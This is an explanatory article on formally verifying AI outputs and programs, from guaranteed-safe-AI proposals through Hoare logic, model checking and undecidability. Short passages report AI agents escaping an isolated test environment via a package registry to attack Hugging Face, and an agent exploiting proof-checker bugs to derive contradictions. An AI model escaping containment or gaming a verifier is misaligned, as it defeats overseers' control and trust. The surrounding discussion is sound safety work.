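# Proving AI Outputs Safe: Formal Verification Against a Safety Specification and a World Model

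## What it means to prove that an AI system's output is safe

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system has a precisely stated property in every case that the stated assumptions allow. Computer scientists have done this for programs since the 1960s, and *Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) notes that companies such as Intel, Microsoft and Amazon were using it on parts of their hardware and software by 2020. Some AI researchers want to extend the practice to AI, so that people would run an AI system, or act on its output, only if it came with a mathematical proof of safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave this proposal its usual name, "guaranteed safe AI", and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists "guaranteed safety by design" as a research direction.

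In this proposal, an output is "safe" if it satisfies a written specification in a written model of the world. Whether it is safe in the ordinary sense depends on how good the specification and the model are, and most of the dispute over the proposal is about that.

### The form of the claim

Proving that an AI system's output is safe means giving a proof, which a simple program can check, that the output satisfies a particular safety specification in a particular world model. One can also make this claim about a whole AI system instead of a single output.

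This form of statement predates its application to AI. Wing gives the classical notation, M ⊨ P, which reads "M satisfies P". M might be a program whose parts run at the same time, and P the property that they never get stuck waiting for one another. If M has to work with something outside itself, the statement also includes a model of that environment, E, and becomes E, M ⊨ P. For example, if M is the code that drives a printer, E might be a model of the operating system. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) expresses the same idea as a conditional: if the environment satisfies certain assumptions, then the behaviour satisfies certain requirements.

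The AI proposal has its own names for the parts. The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects or behaviours are acceptable. The *verifier* is the procedure that establishes whether, or with what probability, the system or output meets the specification relative to the world model.

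Proving anything about outcomes requires a world model. Without one, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a specification can only relate inputs to outputs, as in "Never run the pump faster than 8 units a minute." To prove that the tank will never overflow, one needs a description of what the pump does to the tank. The world model can leave out whatever has no bearing on the specification, and it is separate from any picture of the world that the AI system may have learned.

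### A tank that must not overflow

Suppose a tank contains 60 units of liquid and must never contain more than 95. An AI system proposes pumping in 8 units a minute for 5 minutes. In the world model, the drain removes between 2 and 5 units each minute, the pump delivers exactly the planned amount, and nothing else flows in.

The proof is short. The drain removes at least 2 units a minute, so the level rises by at most 8 − 2 = 6. After 5 minutes it is at most

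60 + 5 × (8 − 2) = 90.

The level cannot have been higher earlier, because the pump always delivers more than the drain can remove. Once the pump stops, the level can only fall. Since 90 is below 95, the verifier accepts the plan.

A 6-minute plan fails because, if the drain removes only 2 units every minute, the level goes 66, 72, 78, 84, 90, 96. An engineer would want to see this sequence, which is a counterexample. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) describes the ordinary verification tool as one that takes in a system, an environment and a property, and outputs yes or no. A no typically comes with a counterexample, and some tools attach a certificate to a yes.

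The model gives a range for the drain, and the proof covers every way the drain could behave within it, so nobody has to predict exactly what the drain will do. Verifiers often deliberately make the range wider than the true one. Such a model is called an *overapproximation*. It allows everything the real system can do and possibly more, so a safety proof about the model also holds for the real system. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people in the same way, by allowing a set of possible behaviours where nobody can predict the actual one.

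The drawback is that the verifier rejects some plans that would have gone well. The 6-minute plan stays within the limit whenever the drain averages at least about 2.2 units a minute, which may be nearly always. Its rejection means only that an overflow is possible under the model.

### Why a clean test record is not a proof

Suppose an engineer had instead tried the 6-minute plan a hundred times, on days when the drain happened to remove at least 3 units a minute. The level would never have passed 90, so every trial would have been safe, but the level could still reach 96 on a day when the drain removed less.

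*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains the gap by the logical form of the two claims. A program is unsafe if a violation exists, so one example settles the question. It is safe only if no input, after any number of steps, leads to a violation, and a finite list of passed tests can't establish that unless the list is known to be complete. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle one could check every state, but n bits of memory have up to 2ⁿ states, and n runs into the billions. A proof avoids checking the cases one at a time. In the tank example, it was enough to show that the level rises by at most 6 in any single minute and then count the minutes.

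Testing finds faults and can support estimates of how often a system fails. Dalrymple and colleagues allow that a car that has driven a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once in a million miles on the same kind of road. But they worry that driving conditions may change. Other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them, and the estimate would then no longer hold. Testing is even less reliable when people are looking for failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release.

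One example of a "for every input" result involves zlib, a widely used library for compressing data. Leo de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, reported that a general-purpose AI had rewritten zlib in Lean and then proved the code correct. Lean is both a programming language and a *proof assistant*, software in which people or machines write proofs and a small core program, the kernel, checks every step. The theorem, which Lean (2026) displays in a presentation, states that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original, for all data no larger than the output limit the user has set. Unlike a proof about the tank, this one needs no model of the world outside the program, because it only relates what goes in to what comes out.

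### Verifying the system or verifying the output

There are two different things one might prove safe, and the difficulty differs enormously between them.

One option is to verify the AI system itself. Suppose a controller reads the current level h and chooses a number of minutes n. Verifying it means proving that h + 6n stays at or below 95 for every reading h it might receive. If the controller follows a written rule, such as "take the largest whole n for which 6n is at most 95 − h", the proof takes one line. If it is a large neural network, the proof requires reasoning about what the network computes at every reading, and nobody designed the network to make that possible. Wing compares such a network to a tangle of if-then-else statements that no programmer would be likely to write.

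The other is a single output. *Output checking* proves something about one plan only, here "8 units a minute for 5 minutes". The sum comes to 90 whether the plan came from a neural network, came from an engineer or was chosen at random. No step of the proof mentions the AI, so the AI can stay unexplained. Dalrymple and colleagues accept either kind of proof, and say that the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the system. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Guaranteed Safe AI*, co-author Nora Ammann described the arrangement as a gate, where an action the AI proposes can affect the world only after the verifier has passed it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) builds a framework for AI agents on this principle. The agent must attach a proof to each action, a program checks the proof before the action runs, and the guarantee is meant to hold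 even for an agent that is trying to break the rules.

Each output needs its own proof, which must cover every state the previous output could have left the system in. After the 5-minute plan, the tank holds between 75 and 90 units. Starting from 90, even one more minute of pumping could bring the level to 96, so the verifier must refuse further pumping until someone reads the gauge. The proofs also protect nothing if the AI can switch on the pump without going through the gate. Nor does a proof of safety show that an output is useful. A plan to do nothing would pass easily, because the specification limits the level but doesn't require the tank to be filled.

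### Finding a proof and checking one

Somebody still has to produce the proof. Anyone can do this for the single tank, but for forty tanks joined by valves, they would have to search a great many candidates for bounds on the levels that all hold at once. Once someone has written the bounds down, checking them is again arithmetic.

The proposal relies on proofs being easier to check than to find. Dalrymple and colleagues compare the search to looking for a needle in a haystack, where the needle is easy to recognise, and say that a checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. Ciliberto and colleagues compare a proof to a solved puzzle and connect the idea to the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. The AI can therefore do the searching without people having to trust it. It produces a *proof certificate*,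 a written proof that a simple program can check. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) compare this to cryptography, where one party produces a short object and another checks it.

We learn very little from a failed search for a proof. Kang and Kim prove that training the proposer better cannot change this in general, because failed attempts look the same whether no proof exists or the right one has not been found yet. A gate therefore has to refuse any output that has not been proved safe, and some safe outputs will never get through.

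The verifier must be *sound*, meaning that whatever it accepts really does meet the specification in the model. A verifier that rejected everything would be sound. Real software can be unsound. Kang and Kim report that Lean's developers fixed several soundness bugs in 2026. An OpenAI model helped to find one of them, and an OpenAI agent turned another into two ways of deriving a contradiction, from which one can "prove" anything. The Lean reference manual puts unreviewed AI-written proofs in the same class as malicious ones, and recommends checking them with several independently written kernels. Even then, the manual lists as a remaining assumption that the kernels don't all share a bug. It also warns that Lean cannot establish whether the statement someone has proved is the one they had in mind.

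### When the drain is blocked

Suppose the AI carries out the accepted 5-minute plan on a day when the drain is blocked. The level reaches 60 + 5 × 8 = 100, which is over the tank's limit. The proof is still valid, but it assumes that the drain removes at least 2 units a minute, which was no longer true of the real tank.

Russell and colleagues describe two ways a verified system can still do harm: its assumptions about the environment can be false, as here, or the requirement itself can be wrong. Their example of a wrong requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which empties its container on the floor and cleans up the same dirt again. The tank's specification also leaves things out, such as where the drained liquid goes.

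One way to repair the model is to allow for a blocked drain, so that the drain removes anywhere from 0 to 5 units a minute.

| Length of plan | Highest level if the drain removes 2 to 5 | Highest level if the drain removes 0 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 84 | 92 |
| 5 minutes | 90 | 100 |
| 6 minutes | 96 | 108 |

With the wider model, the verifier accepts only the 4-minute plan. That loses just one minute of pumping, but other things besides the drain can go wrong. The gauge might read 60 when the true level is 66, or a second pipe might leak into the tank. Each addition to the model shortens the plans that pass, until perhaps none do. Seshia and colleagues expected this problem with a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, where a model loose enough to cover everything would raise so many false alarms that verification would be useless. They added that it may be impossible even to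 list the things the model should describe.

Another repair is to watch for signs that the model is wrong and have a trustworthy backup system that can take over, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend. This would save the tank because the error shows up well before the harm does. With the drain blocked, the level is 68 after one minute, above the model's maximum of 66 for that time, and an operator could stop the pump with plenty of room to spare.

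A real incident in July 2026 had the same structure. AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment escaped through its package registry, a service for fetching software, and attacked the company Hugging Face. According to Kang and Kim, the tests of the environment had treated the registry only as a channel for fetching packages, but the deployed registry could also be made to send its own requests. Nobody had proved that the environment was secure. Kang and Kim argue that such a proof would have been valid for the environment as modelled, and the agents would still have escaped.

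Someone verifying programs decades ago would have recognized much of the tank example, including the assumptions in the statement, the worst case taken over a range, and the small checker. Russell and colleagues see the main difference as that traditional software is correct or incorrect relative to a fixed, known model of the machine it runs on, whereas an AI system acts in surroundings that its designers only partly know.

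## How programs came to be proved correct

In June 1949, at a conference in Cambridge for the new EDSAC computer, Alan Turing gave a talk on how one person could check another's program. He compared it to checking a long addition. If the page shows only the final total, the checker has to do the whole sum at one sitting because of the carries. If it also shows the total of each column, the checker can check the columns separately and in any order. Turing wanted programmers to give similar help by writing down what the computer's memory should contain at various points in the program. *How can we reason about software?* (Leroy, 2021) reproduces his note.

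Turing's example was a program that computes n!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n, using only addition. At one point the programmer claims that one memory location contains r! and another contains s times r!. The next instruction adds the first to the second. The checker only has to confirm that the second location now contains (s + 1) times r!, and can do this without knowing the rest of the program.

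The checker also has to confirm that the program stops, so Turing asked the programmer to supply a quantity that gets smaller at every step and reaches zero when the machine halts. If chosen suitably, this quantity also gives an upper limit on the running time.

Turing admitted that he had ignored the condition that n! must be less than 2⁴⁰ for the program to give the right answer. The condition fails from n = 15 onwards, since 2⁴⁰ is about 1.1 trillion and 15! is about 1.3 trillion.

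According to *A large routine* (Wiedijk, 2016), the talk already contained the main ideas behind today's program proofs, but few people know of it. Eighteen years after the talk, Floyd rediscovered the approach and generalized it in *Assigning Meanings to Programs* (1967). Floyd drew a program as a flowchart and attached a statement to every arrow. For each box, one proves that if the statement on the arrow leading in is true, the statement on the arrow leading out will be true once the box has run. If the first statement is true at the start, the next one must be true after one step, another after two steps, and so on, so a handful of small proofs can cover runs of any length. Floyd also saw that a computer might do much of the work, with the programmer supplying statements only at the entrances and at one point in each innermost loop.

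### Hoare's rules

Two years later, Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, applied Floyd's method to program text instead of flowcharts. In modern notation, the basic statement is

{P} C {Q}

which people now call a Hoare triple. It means that if P is true before the program C runs, and C finishes, then Q is true afterwards. P is the *precondition* and Q is the *postcondition*.

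Hoare gave a rule for each way of building a program. The simplest instruction is an assignment, v := e, which computes the value of e and stores it in v. Its rule is

{Q with e in place of v} v := e {Q}.

To reason about an assignment v := e, one starts with the condition that should hold afterwards and replaces v with e to find the condition that must hold beforehand. For example, for x to be between 1 and 10 after x := x + 1, x + 1 must be between 1 and 10 before it.

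For two instructions in sequence, the postcondition of the first must be the precondition of the second. If {P} C₁ {A} and {A} C₂ {Q}, then {P} C₁; C₂ {Q}. Another rule allows ordinary logic between steps, so one can always assume more beforehand or conclude less afterwards.

Loops are harder, because nobody knows in advance how many times a loop will run. Hoare's rule uses an *invariant*, a statement I that is true at the start and stays true after every pass:

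If {I and B} C {I}, then {I} while B do C {I and not B}.

Here B is the condition for repeating the loop. Proving that a single pass preserves I shows that I is still true when the loop ends, however many passes it took. B must be false at that point, because otherwise the loop would have continued.

In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) says that Hoare's proofs are mathematically equivalent to Floyd's but became standard because they follow the structure of the program. One can prove each part separately and then combine the results.

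### Division, line by line

Hoare's own example was a program that divides x by y by subtracting y over and over. It keeps the remainder in r and counts the subtractions in q. Suppose all the numbers are whole numbers, x is at least 0 and y is at least 1. Here is the program, with a statement in braces before and after each instruction:

```
{x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1}
r := x
{x = r and r ≥ 0}
q := 0
{x = q·y + r and r ≥ 0}
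while r ≥ y do
    {x = q·y + r and r ≥ y}
    r := r − y
    {x = (q + 1)·y + r and r ≥ 0}
    q := q + 1
    {x = q·y + r and r ≥ 0}
{x = q·y + r and 0 ≤ r < y}
```

The invariant is x = q·y + r and r ≥ 0. It appears just before the loop and at the end of each pass.

The first two instructions make it true. After r := x, the remainder equals x, which is at least 0 by the precondition. After q := 0, the product q·y is 0, so x = q·y + r reduces to x = r.

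Now suppose the invariant is true and the loop goes round again, so r ≥ y. We work backwards from the end of the pass, where we want x = q·y + r and r ≥ 0. The last instruction adds 1 to q, so before it we need x = (q + 1)·y + r and r ≥ 0. The instruction before that subtracts y from r, so before it we need

x = (q + 1)·y + (r − y) and r − y ≥ 0.

The extra y cancels, leaving x = q·y + r and r ≥ y. The first follows from the invariant and the second from the loop condition, so each pass preserves the invariant.

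When the loop ends, r is less than y. Together with the invariant, this gives the postcondition that x = q·y + r, with r between 0 and y − 1, which means q is the quotient and r is the remainder.

We still have to show that the loop ends. Each pass lowers r by y, which is at least 1 and never changes, and the invariant keeps r from going below 0. Since r starts at x, the loop makes at most x passes. Floyd, who also used division as an example, attached a pair of numbers to every arrow and showed that the pair got smaller at every step. Filliâtre gives a machine-checked version in *Program proofs from Floyd's Assigning Meanings to Programs (1967)* and remarks that Floyd's approach is more complicated than necessary.

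With x = 17 and y = 5, the program runs as follows.

| | q | r | q·5 + r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the loop | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| After 1 pass | 1 | 12 | 17 |
| After 2 passes | 2 | 7 | 17 |
| After 3 passes | 3 | 2 | 17 |

Since 2 is less than 5, the loop stops with quotient 3 and remainder 2.

### Dividing by zero

If y is 0, the program subtracts 0 from 17, and because r is still at least 0, it repeats the loop. The remainder r stays at 17 while q increases forever.

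The invariant remains true throughout, because 17 = q·0 + 17 whatever q is, and the argument that each pass preserves it still works. But the proof that the loop ends fails, because it needed y to be at least 1. Nothing in the program ensures this. Whoever runs the program has to, so the proof depended on an assumption about the program's surroundings.

Hoare's version of the theorem allowed y = 0. He assumed that no number was negative and otherwise used the precondition "true", which adds no restriction. His theorem is correct because a Hoare triple only describes what happens if the program finishes, and with y = 0 it never does. Hoare acknowledged that his rules couldn't prove that a program stops. A triple like his expresses what is now called *partial correctness*, while *total correctness* also requires the program to finish.

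Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, built termination into the definition. For a program S and a desired result R, Dijkstra defined the *weakest precondition*, wp(S, R), as the condition that holds in exactly those starting states from which S is certain to finish with R true. For assignments it agrees with Hoare's rule, and for a sequence one works backwards through the instructions:

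wp(S₁; S₂, R) = wp(S₁, wp(S₂, R)).

For a loop, Dijkstra asked which starting states lead to the right result after at most k passes, and then combined the answers for every k. In the division program, the loop needs no passes if x is from 0 to y − 1, at most one pass if x is from 0 to 2y − 1, and at most k passes if x is from 0 to (k + 1)·y − 1. When y is at least 1, these ranges together include every x from 0 upwards. When y is 0 or negative, they are all empty. The weakest precondition is therefore x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 1, so the program needs exactly the assumptions we started with.

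In practice people seldom work through every k. They look for an invariant and a shrinking quantity instead. Dijkstra thought finding these took "invention", unlike much of the rest of the proof.

### Programs that are not supposed to stop

A Hoare triple describes the state a program ends in, so it doesn't help with an operating system. Pnueli (1977) wrote in *The Temporal Logic of Programs* that halting is the abnormal case for such a program. Its correctness depends on how it behaves while running, such as whether it answers every request.

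Pnueli proposed describing this behaviour with temporal logic, which philosophers had developed for reasoning about time. It adds two operators to ordinary logic. G p means that p is true now and always will be, and F p means that p is true now or will be at some later moment. They can be combined, as in

G(request → F grant),

which means that whenever someone makes a request, the system eventually grants it. The formula sets no deadline, so a system that took a century over each request would satisfy it. Pnueli left questions of how long for other methods.

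*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) named the two main kinds of property. A *safety* property describes what a program is allowed to do, and a *liveness* property describes what it must eventually do. For the division program, "if it stops, the answer is right" is a safety property and "it stops" is a liveness property. When y = 0, the program never stops, so only the safety property holds.

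For the tank from earlier, "the level never exceeds 95" is a safety property, and "the level eventually reaches 85" is a liveness property. A system breaks a safety property at a definite moment, but no finite record can show that it has broken this liveness property, because the level might still reach 85 later. In 1985 Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider proved that any property of a single run of a program is a combination of a safety property and a liveness property.

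One proves a safety property much as with the loop above, by finding an invariant that is true at the start and that no possible step can make false. Proving liveness often requires an assumption about the program's surroundings. Pnueli considered several programs taking turns on a computer, and assumed that the turns were *fair*, meaning that no program that was ready to run would wait forever. Without that assumption, even a well-written program might never get to answer a request.

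### Searching every reachable state

In 1981 Edmund Clarke and Allen Emerson in the United States, and Joseph Sifakis in France, published a way of checking temporal properties called *model checking*. A computer explores every state a system can reach, so nobody has to write a proof. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis (2009) describe the method in *Model Checking*, a lecture they gave after winning the Turing Award for it.

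Suppose a controller reads the tank's level at the start of every minute and runs the pump for that minute if the level is 90 or less. As before, the pump adds 8 units a minute and the level starts at 60, but the drain now removes 2, 3, 4 or 5 units a minute. We want to know whether the level can ever exceed 95.

The model checker starts at 60 and works out the possible levels a minute later, which are 63, 64, 65 and 66. It does the same from each of those, and continues until it finds a violation or runs out of new levels. Here it finds a violation:

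60, 66, 72, 78, 84, 90, 96.

The controller should not switch the pump on at 90. If we change the rule to 89 or less, the search ends after finding 34 reachable levels, which are 60 and every whole number from 63 to 95. This proves that the tank will never overflow in this model, however long the controller runs. Nobody had to think of an invariant, because the list of reachable levels is itself an invariant.

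Clarke and colleagues say some people use model checking only to get counterexamples like this one. In one case they report, a checker took 69 seconds to find an error that appeared after 37 steps in a circuit with 9,510 one-bit memory cells. That checker looked only for errors that appear within a chosen number of steps, so finding none would not by itself have proved the circuit correct.

A counterexample to a liveness property is a run that goes on forever without the required event happening. If the drain can remove up to 8 units a minute, it might remove 8 every minute, and the level would stay at 60 and never reach 85. The checker would report this as a loop from 60 back to 60. We could rule it out by adding a fairness assumption that the drain removes less than 8 units infinitely often. The level would then have to reach 85 eventually.

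Model checking is hard to scale because the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of parts in the system. One remedy is to search an overapproximation, a simpler model that allows everything the system can do and possibly more. If the simpler model is safe, so is the system, but a violation in the model may be impossible in the system. For example, if we left out the controller's rule and let the pump be on or off at any level, the checker would report that the pump might be running when the level is 95. Clarke and colleagues describe tools that test each such counterexample on the detailed system. If it turns out to be impossible, the tools add enough detail to the simpler model to exclude it and search again.

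### From preconditions to a model of the surroundings

The assumption that y is at least 1 applies only when the division program starts. Hoare also worried about the machine the program runs on. When a number gets too big, one machine may stop with an error, another may keep the largest number it can store, and a third may go back to 0. He wanted any proof that relied on one of these behaviours to list it as a precondition. Turing's limit of 2⁴⁰ would then have been part of the theorem, and anyone moving the program to another machine could see what to check. Hoare hoped that people would eventually prove the program, the compiler that translates it for the machine, and the hardware all correct, leaving only the reliability of the electronics in doubt.

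Preconditions are not enough when something else can act while the program runs. Suppose the division program starts with x = 17 and y = 5, and after the first pass another program sharing the same memory sets y to 0. The precondition was true at the start, but the loop will never end. Two programs that each add 1 to a shared counter can also interfere with each other. If both read 0 before either writes its answer, both write 1, and the counter ends at 1 instead of 2.

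In *Tentative Steps Toward a Development Method for Interfering Programs*, Jones dealt with this by adding two conditions to the precondition and postcondition. A *rely* condition describes what the program assumes other programs may do while it runs, and a *guarantee* condition describes what it may do to them. The division program could rely on no other program changing x, y, q or r, and guarantee that it changes only q and r. Two programs can safely run together if each one's guarantee ensures what the other relies on.

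The surroundings of a program need not be other programs. Pnueli (1990) used the term *reactive systems* for those that interact continually with their environment, and included programs that control industrial plants. For these, the assumptions can take the form of a separate model. In the tank example, the controller's rule is one model and the drain's possible behaviour is another, and the checker explores what they can do together. This is the E in the notation E, M ⊨ P. We can change it without touching the controller. If we allow the drain to be blocked, so that it removes anywhere from 0 to 5 units, the 89 rule that was safe before now fails:

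60, 68, 76, 84, 89, 97.

Lowering the limit to 87 makes the controller safe again, since the level can then rise to at most 87 + 8 = 95.

Clarke and colleagues say that it is fairly easy to generate an exact model of hardware automatically from its design, but that modelling software first requires a precise definition of what the programming language means. In 2009 they did not know how to model hardware and software working together in as much detail as either alone. An engineer modelling a drain has no design file that determines what it will do, and must decide from experience and measurement whether to allow for a blockage.

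## Why proofs are hard even for short programs

The proof of the division program took about a page, and once we had the invariant, the rest was school algebra. Other programs just as short are much harder to prove correct. Nobody knows whether one particular three-line loop always stops, and a 1980s proof of a short search program missed an error that broke someone's software about twenty years later.

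### No procedure can decide every program

In 1936 Turing proved that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop. Suppose there were such a procedure, H. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to find out whether p would stop if given its own text as input. D loops forever if H returns "stops", and stops if H returns "runs forever".

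Now give D its own text as input. If H answers that D stops, D runs forever, and if H answers that D runs forever, D stops. H is wrong either way, so no such H can exist. The question H was meant to answer is the *halting problem*.

Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to every property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has such a property. For example, no procedure can always determine whether a program ever gives the order "run the pump at 9". For any program p, we can write a new program that runs p, discards its results, and then gives that order. The new program gives the order exactly when p stops, so a procedure that could always detect the order would also solve the halting problem.

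Both theorems rule out a single procedure that accepts every program, always answers and is never wrong. We can still prove things about some programs, as we did when we showed that the division program stops for every y from 1 upwards. A tool can also avoid the problem by sometimes answering "unknown". *Termination Proofs for Systems Code*, by Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, describes a tool that tries to prove that programs stop. It can handle code more than 20,000 lines long, and the three tested it on device drivers, the programs through which an operating system controls hardware. When they later wrote that proving termination is "not always impossible", a column in Communications of the ACM explained that they had not solved the halting problem.

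Such tools have to compromise. *Termination Analysis without the Tears* divides the methods into those with strong guarantees that work only in limited circumstances and those with weak guarantees that work widely.

The halting problem also limits what we can prove. For any sound proof system whose proofs a program can check, there is a program that runs forever but that the system can't prove runs forever. If the system could prove this for every program that runs forever, we could decide whether any program halts by running it while searching through all possible proofs, until either it stopped or we found a proof that it never would. This is impossible because no algorithm can solve the halting problem.

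### Finding a statement that preserves itself

Even when a proof exists, someone has to find it, and for a loop that usually means finding an invariant. Bradley, in *Understanding IC3*, discusses a loop much like this one:

```
x := 1
y := 1
repeat forever
    x := x + y
    y := x + y
```

The pair x, y starts at 1, 1 and becomes 2, 3, then 5, 8, then 13, 21. Although x never falls below 1, "x ≥ 1" doesn't work as the invariant. It is true at the start, but Hoare's rule also requires that a pass beginning in *any* state with x ≥ 1 ends with x ≥ 1. If x = 1 and y = −5, the new x is −4. The program never reaches x = 1, y = −5, but "x ≥ 1" doesn't exclude it.

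The remedy is to prove a stronger statement. If x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1, then the new x is at least 2 and the new y is at least 3, so each pass preserves "x ≥ 1 and y ≥ 1". The stronger statement is easier to prove because it also lets us assume more at the start of each pass. "y ≥ 1" alone would not have worked either, because a very negative x makes the new y negative.

Working backwards, as Dijkstra did, doesn't lead to this invariant. For x to be at least 1 after one pass, we need x + y ≥ 1 beforehand. For two passes we need 2x + 3y ≥ 1, for three 5x + 8y ≥ 1, and so on forever. Each new condition excludes some pairs that met all the earlier ones. For instance, if x = 8 and y = −5, x is still 1 after two passes but falls to 0 on the third. Someone has to notice that one simple fact about y, together with x ≥ 1, implies all these conditions.

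Bradley's algorithm, IC3, automates some of this noticing. It looks for a state that satisfies the property but can lead to a violation in one step, such as x = 1, y = −5. It then tries to find a simple statement that excludes this state and many others, and may assume the original property while doing so. This assumption is sound, though it looks circular, as long as both statements are true at the start and each step preserves them together. For a system with finitely many states, the search eventually finds either an invariant or a violation, although it may take far too long.

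### More states than anyone can list

Turing's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A program running by itself on a real machine must either stop or eventually return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. In principle, then, we could wait to see which happens.

Checking every possible combination of values can take too long, even for a short program. Three 64-bit integers have 2¹⁹² combinations, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. A billion computers, each checking a billion combinations a second, would need more than 10²² times the age of the universe to check them all.

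This growth is the *state explosion* that limits model checking. The controller in the last section had one tank, which could reach only 34 levels. Forty tanks, each at any of 34 levels, would have 34⁴⁰ combinations of levels, about 2 × 10⁶¹, and each additional tank would multiply that number by 34.

The number of possible executions also grows when programs run at the same time. The steps of two ten-step programs can run in 184,756 different orders, and those of three such programs in about 5.6 trillion. An error may appear in only a few of these orders.

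Proofs can avoid the state explosion by handling many states at once. IC3, for example, excludes a large set of states with one statement. But this only works if the system is regular enough for short statements to describe it, which isn't guaranteed.

### A three-line loop that nobody can prove stops

Sometimes the mathematics is too hard for anyone. Start with a whole number n of at least 1 and run this loop:

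```
while n ≠ 1 do
    if n is even then n := n/2
    else n := 3·n + 1
```

From 6, the loop goes through 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1, and then stops. From 27, it takes 111 steps to reach 1 and climbs as high as 9,232 along the way.

The Collatz conjecture is that the loop stops whatever number we start with. Nobody has proved or disproved it, and ProofAtlas, a website for machine-checked mathematics, lists it as open. *Collatz's Fiendish Conjecture* (Evans, 2026), a newspaper column, quotes the mathematician Paul Erdős: "Mathematics may not be ready for such problems."

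The only difficulty is proving that the loop terminates. Proving partial correctness, meaning that n = 1 if the loop stops, is trivial because the loop condition guarantees it. But to find Dijkstra's weakest precondition for the same result, we would have to know exactly which numbers eventually reach 1.

There is good reason to expect that they all do. An odd n is followed by 3n + 1, which is always even, so at least one halving comes next. On average there are two halvings, which leaves about three quarters of the original number. But some starting number might keep getting fewer halvings than average and never reach 1. Chang (2026), in *Exploring Collatz Dynamics with Human-LLM Collaboration*, identifies the obstacle as getting from this average behaviour to a guarantee for every starting number.

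In September 2026 Lech Mazur released a machine-checked proof on ProofAtlas of a weaker result. It shows that below any sufficiently large limit, at least a fixed fraction of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 ln n steps. For n = 27 that would be about 34 steps, and 27 takes longer. Under the theorem, the numbers outside that fraction could also take longer or never reach 1.

Someone verifying a program that contains this loop would have to either solve the conjecture or change the program. They could, for example, limit the loop to a million passes. Proving that it stops would then be easy, but they could no longer guarantee that n would be 1 at the end.

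### The binary search error

Binary search finds a value in a sorted list by looking at the middle item and discarding the half that cannot contain the value. It repeats this until it finds the value or nothing is left. The usual program stores the two ends of the remaining part as low and high, and calculates the middle as

mid := (low + high) / 2,

rounded down. The invariant is that if the value is in the list at all, it is somewhere from low to high.

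People get binary search wrong surprisingly often. A quiz on the blog of Communications of the ACM showed readers a series of short versions, each of which failed on some input. The computer scientist Jon Bentley used to give binary search to new doctoral students as an exercise in thinking about invariants. Joshua Bloch, one of those students, recalls in *Extra, Extra* (2006) that most of the class got it wrong.

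Bentley published a version of binary search in the book *Programming Pearls* (1986), proved it correct and then tested it. Bloch later wrote a version for Java's standard library. Both contained the same error, and the one in Java went unnoticed for about nine years.

The error is in the sum low + high. In Java, an ordinary integer can be at most 2,147,483,647. If low is 1.2 billion and high is 1.5 billion, the sum should be 2.7 billion, which exceeds that limit, so the machine wraps it round to −1,594,967,296. Halving this gives a negative position in the list, and the program fails. This can only happen in a list of roughly a billion items or more, and Bloch says lists that long were inconceivable in the 1980s.

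Bentley's reasoning was correct for ordinary whole numbers, where the average of low and high always lies between them. The machine's integers don't behave that way when they get too big. Our earlier "proof" of the loop with x and y has the same flaw. With 64-bit integers, x becomes negative on the 46th pass.

We can fix the program by calculating low + (high − low)/2 instead, because no intermediate result is then bigger than high. Or we can keep the original line and add the precondition that the list has at most 2³⁰ items. Bloch also suggested a fix for C and C++, but the rules of those languages did not guarantee that it would work, so Bloch replaced it in 2008.

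Bloch concluded that programs must be tested as well as proved correct. That is good advice, but Bentley did test the program, and no ordinary test in the 1980s would have used a list long enough to trigger the bug. A proof based on the machine's own arithmetic would have exposed it, because the step about the average would have failed.

### Who reads the proof?

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, predicted that program proofs would fail because nobody would ever read them, a reason largely unrelated to the difficulties above.

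"Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" argues that a written proof isn't enough to make mathematicians believe a theorem. Their confidence grows as they explain the proof to each other, look for mistakes, restate it in their own terms and use the theorem in other work. Mistakes can still last for years. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group of topologists reached contradictory results and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find the other's error.

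De Millo and colleagues argued that program proofs would get none of this attention because they are long, shallow and dull. They imagined a programmer who submits 300 lines of code to an automatic verifier, gets back a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED", and can only take the result on faith.

They also doubted that anyone could produce such proofs for real software. People's wishes are informal, so someone has to translate them into a specification, and no proof can show that the translation is right. Real specifications are also long and keep changing. The French national railway's payroll, for example, involved more than 3,000 pay rates. Since changing one line can wreck a program, they saw no reason to think an old proof would help with a new version.

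They also worried about overconfidence, which they called the Titanic effect. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verification, had made no special provision for handling errors while a program was running, because they expected every Euclid program to have a proof.

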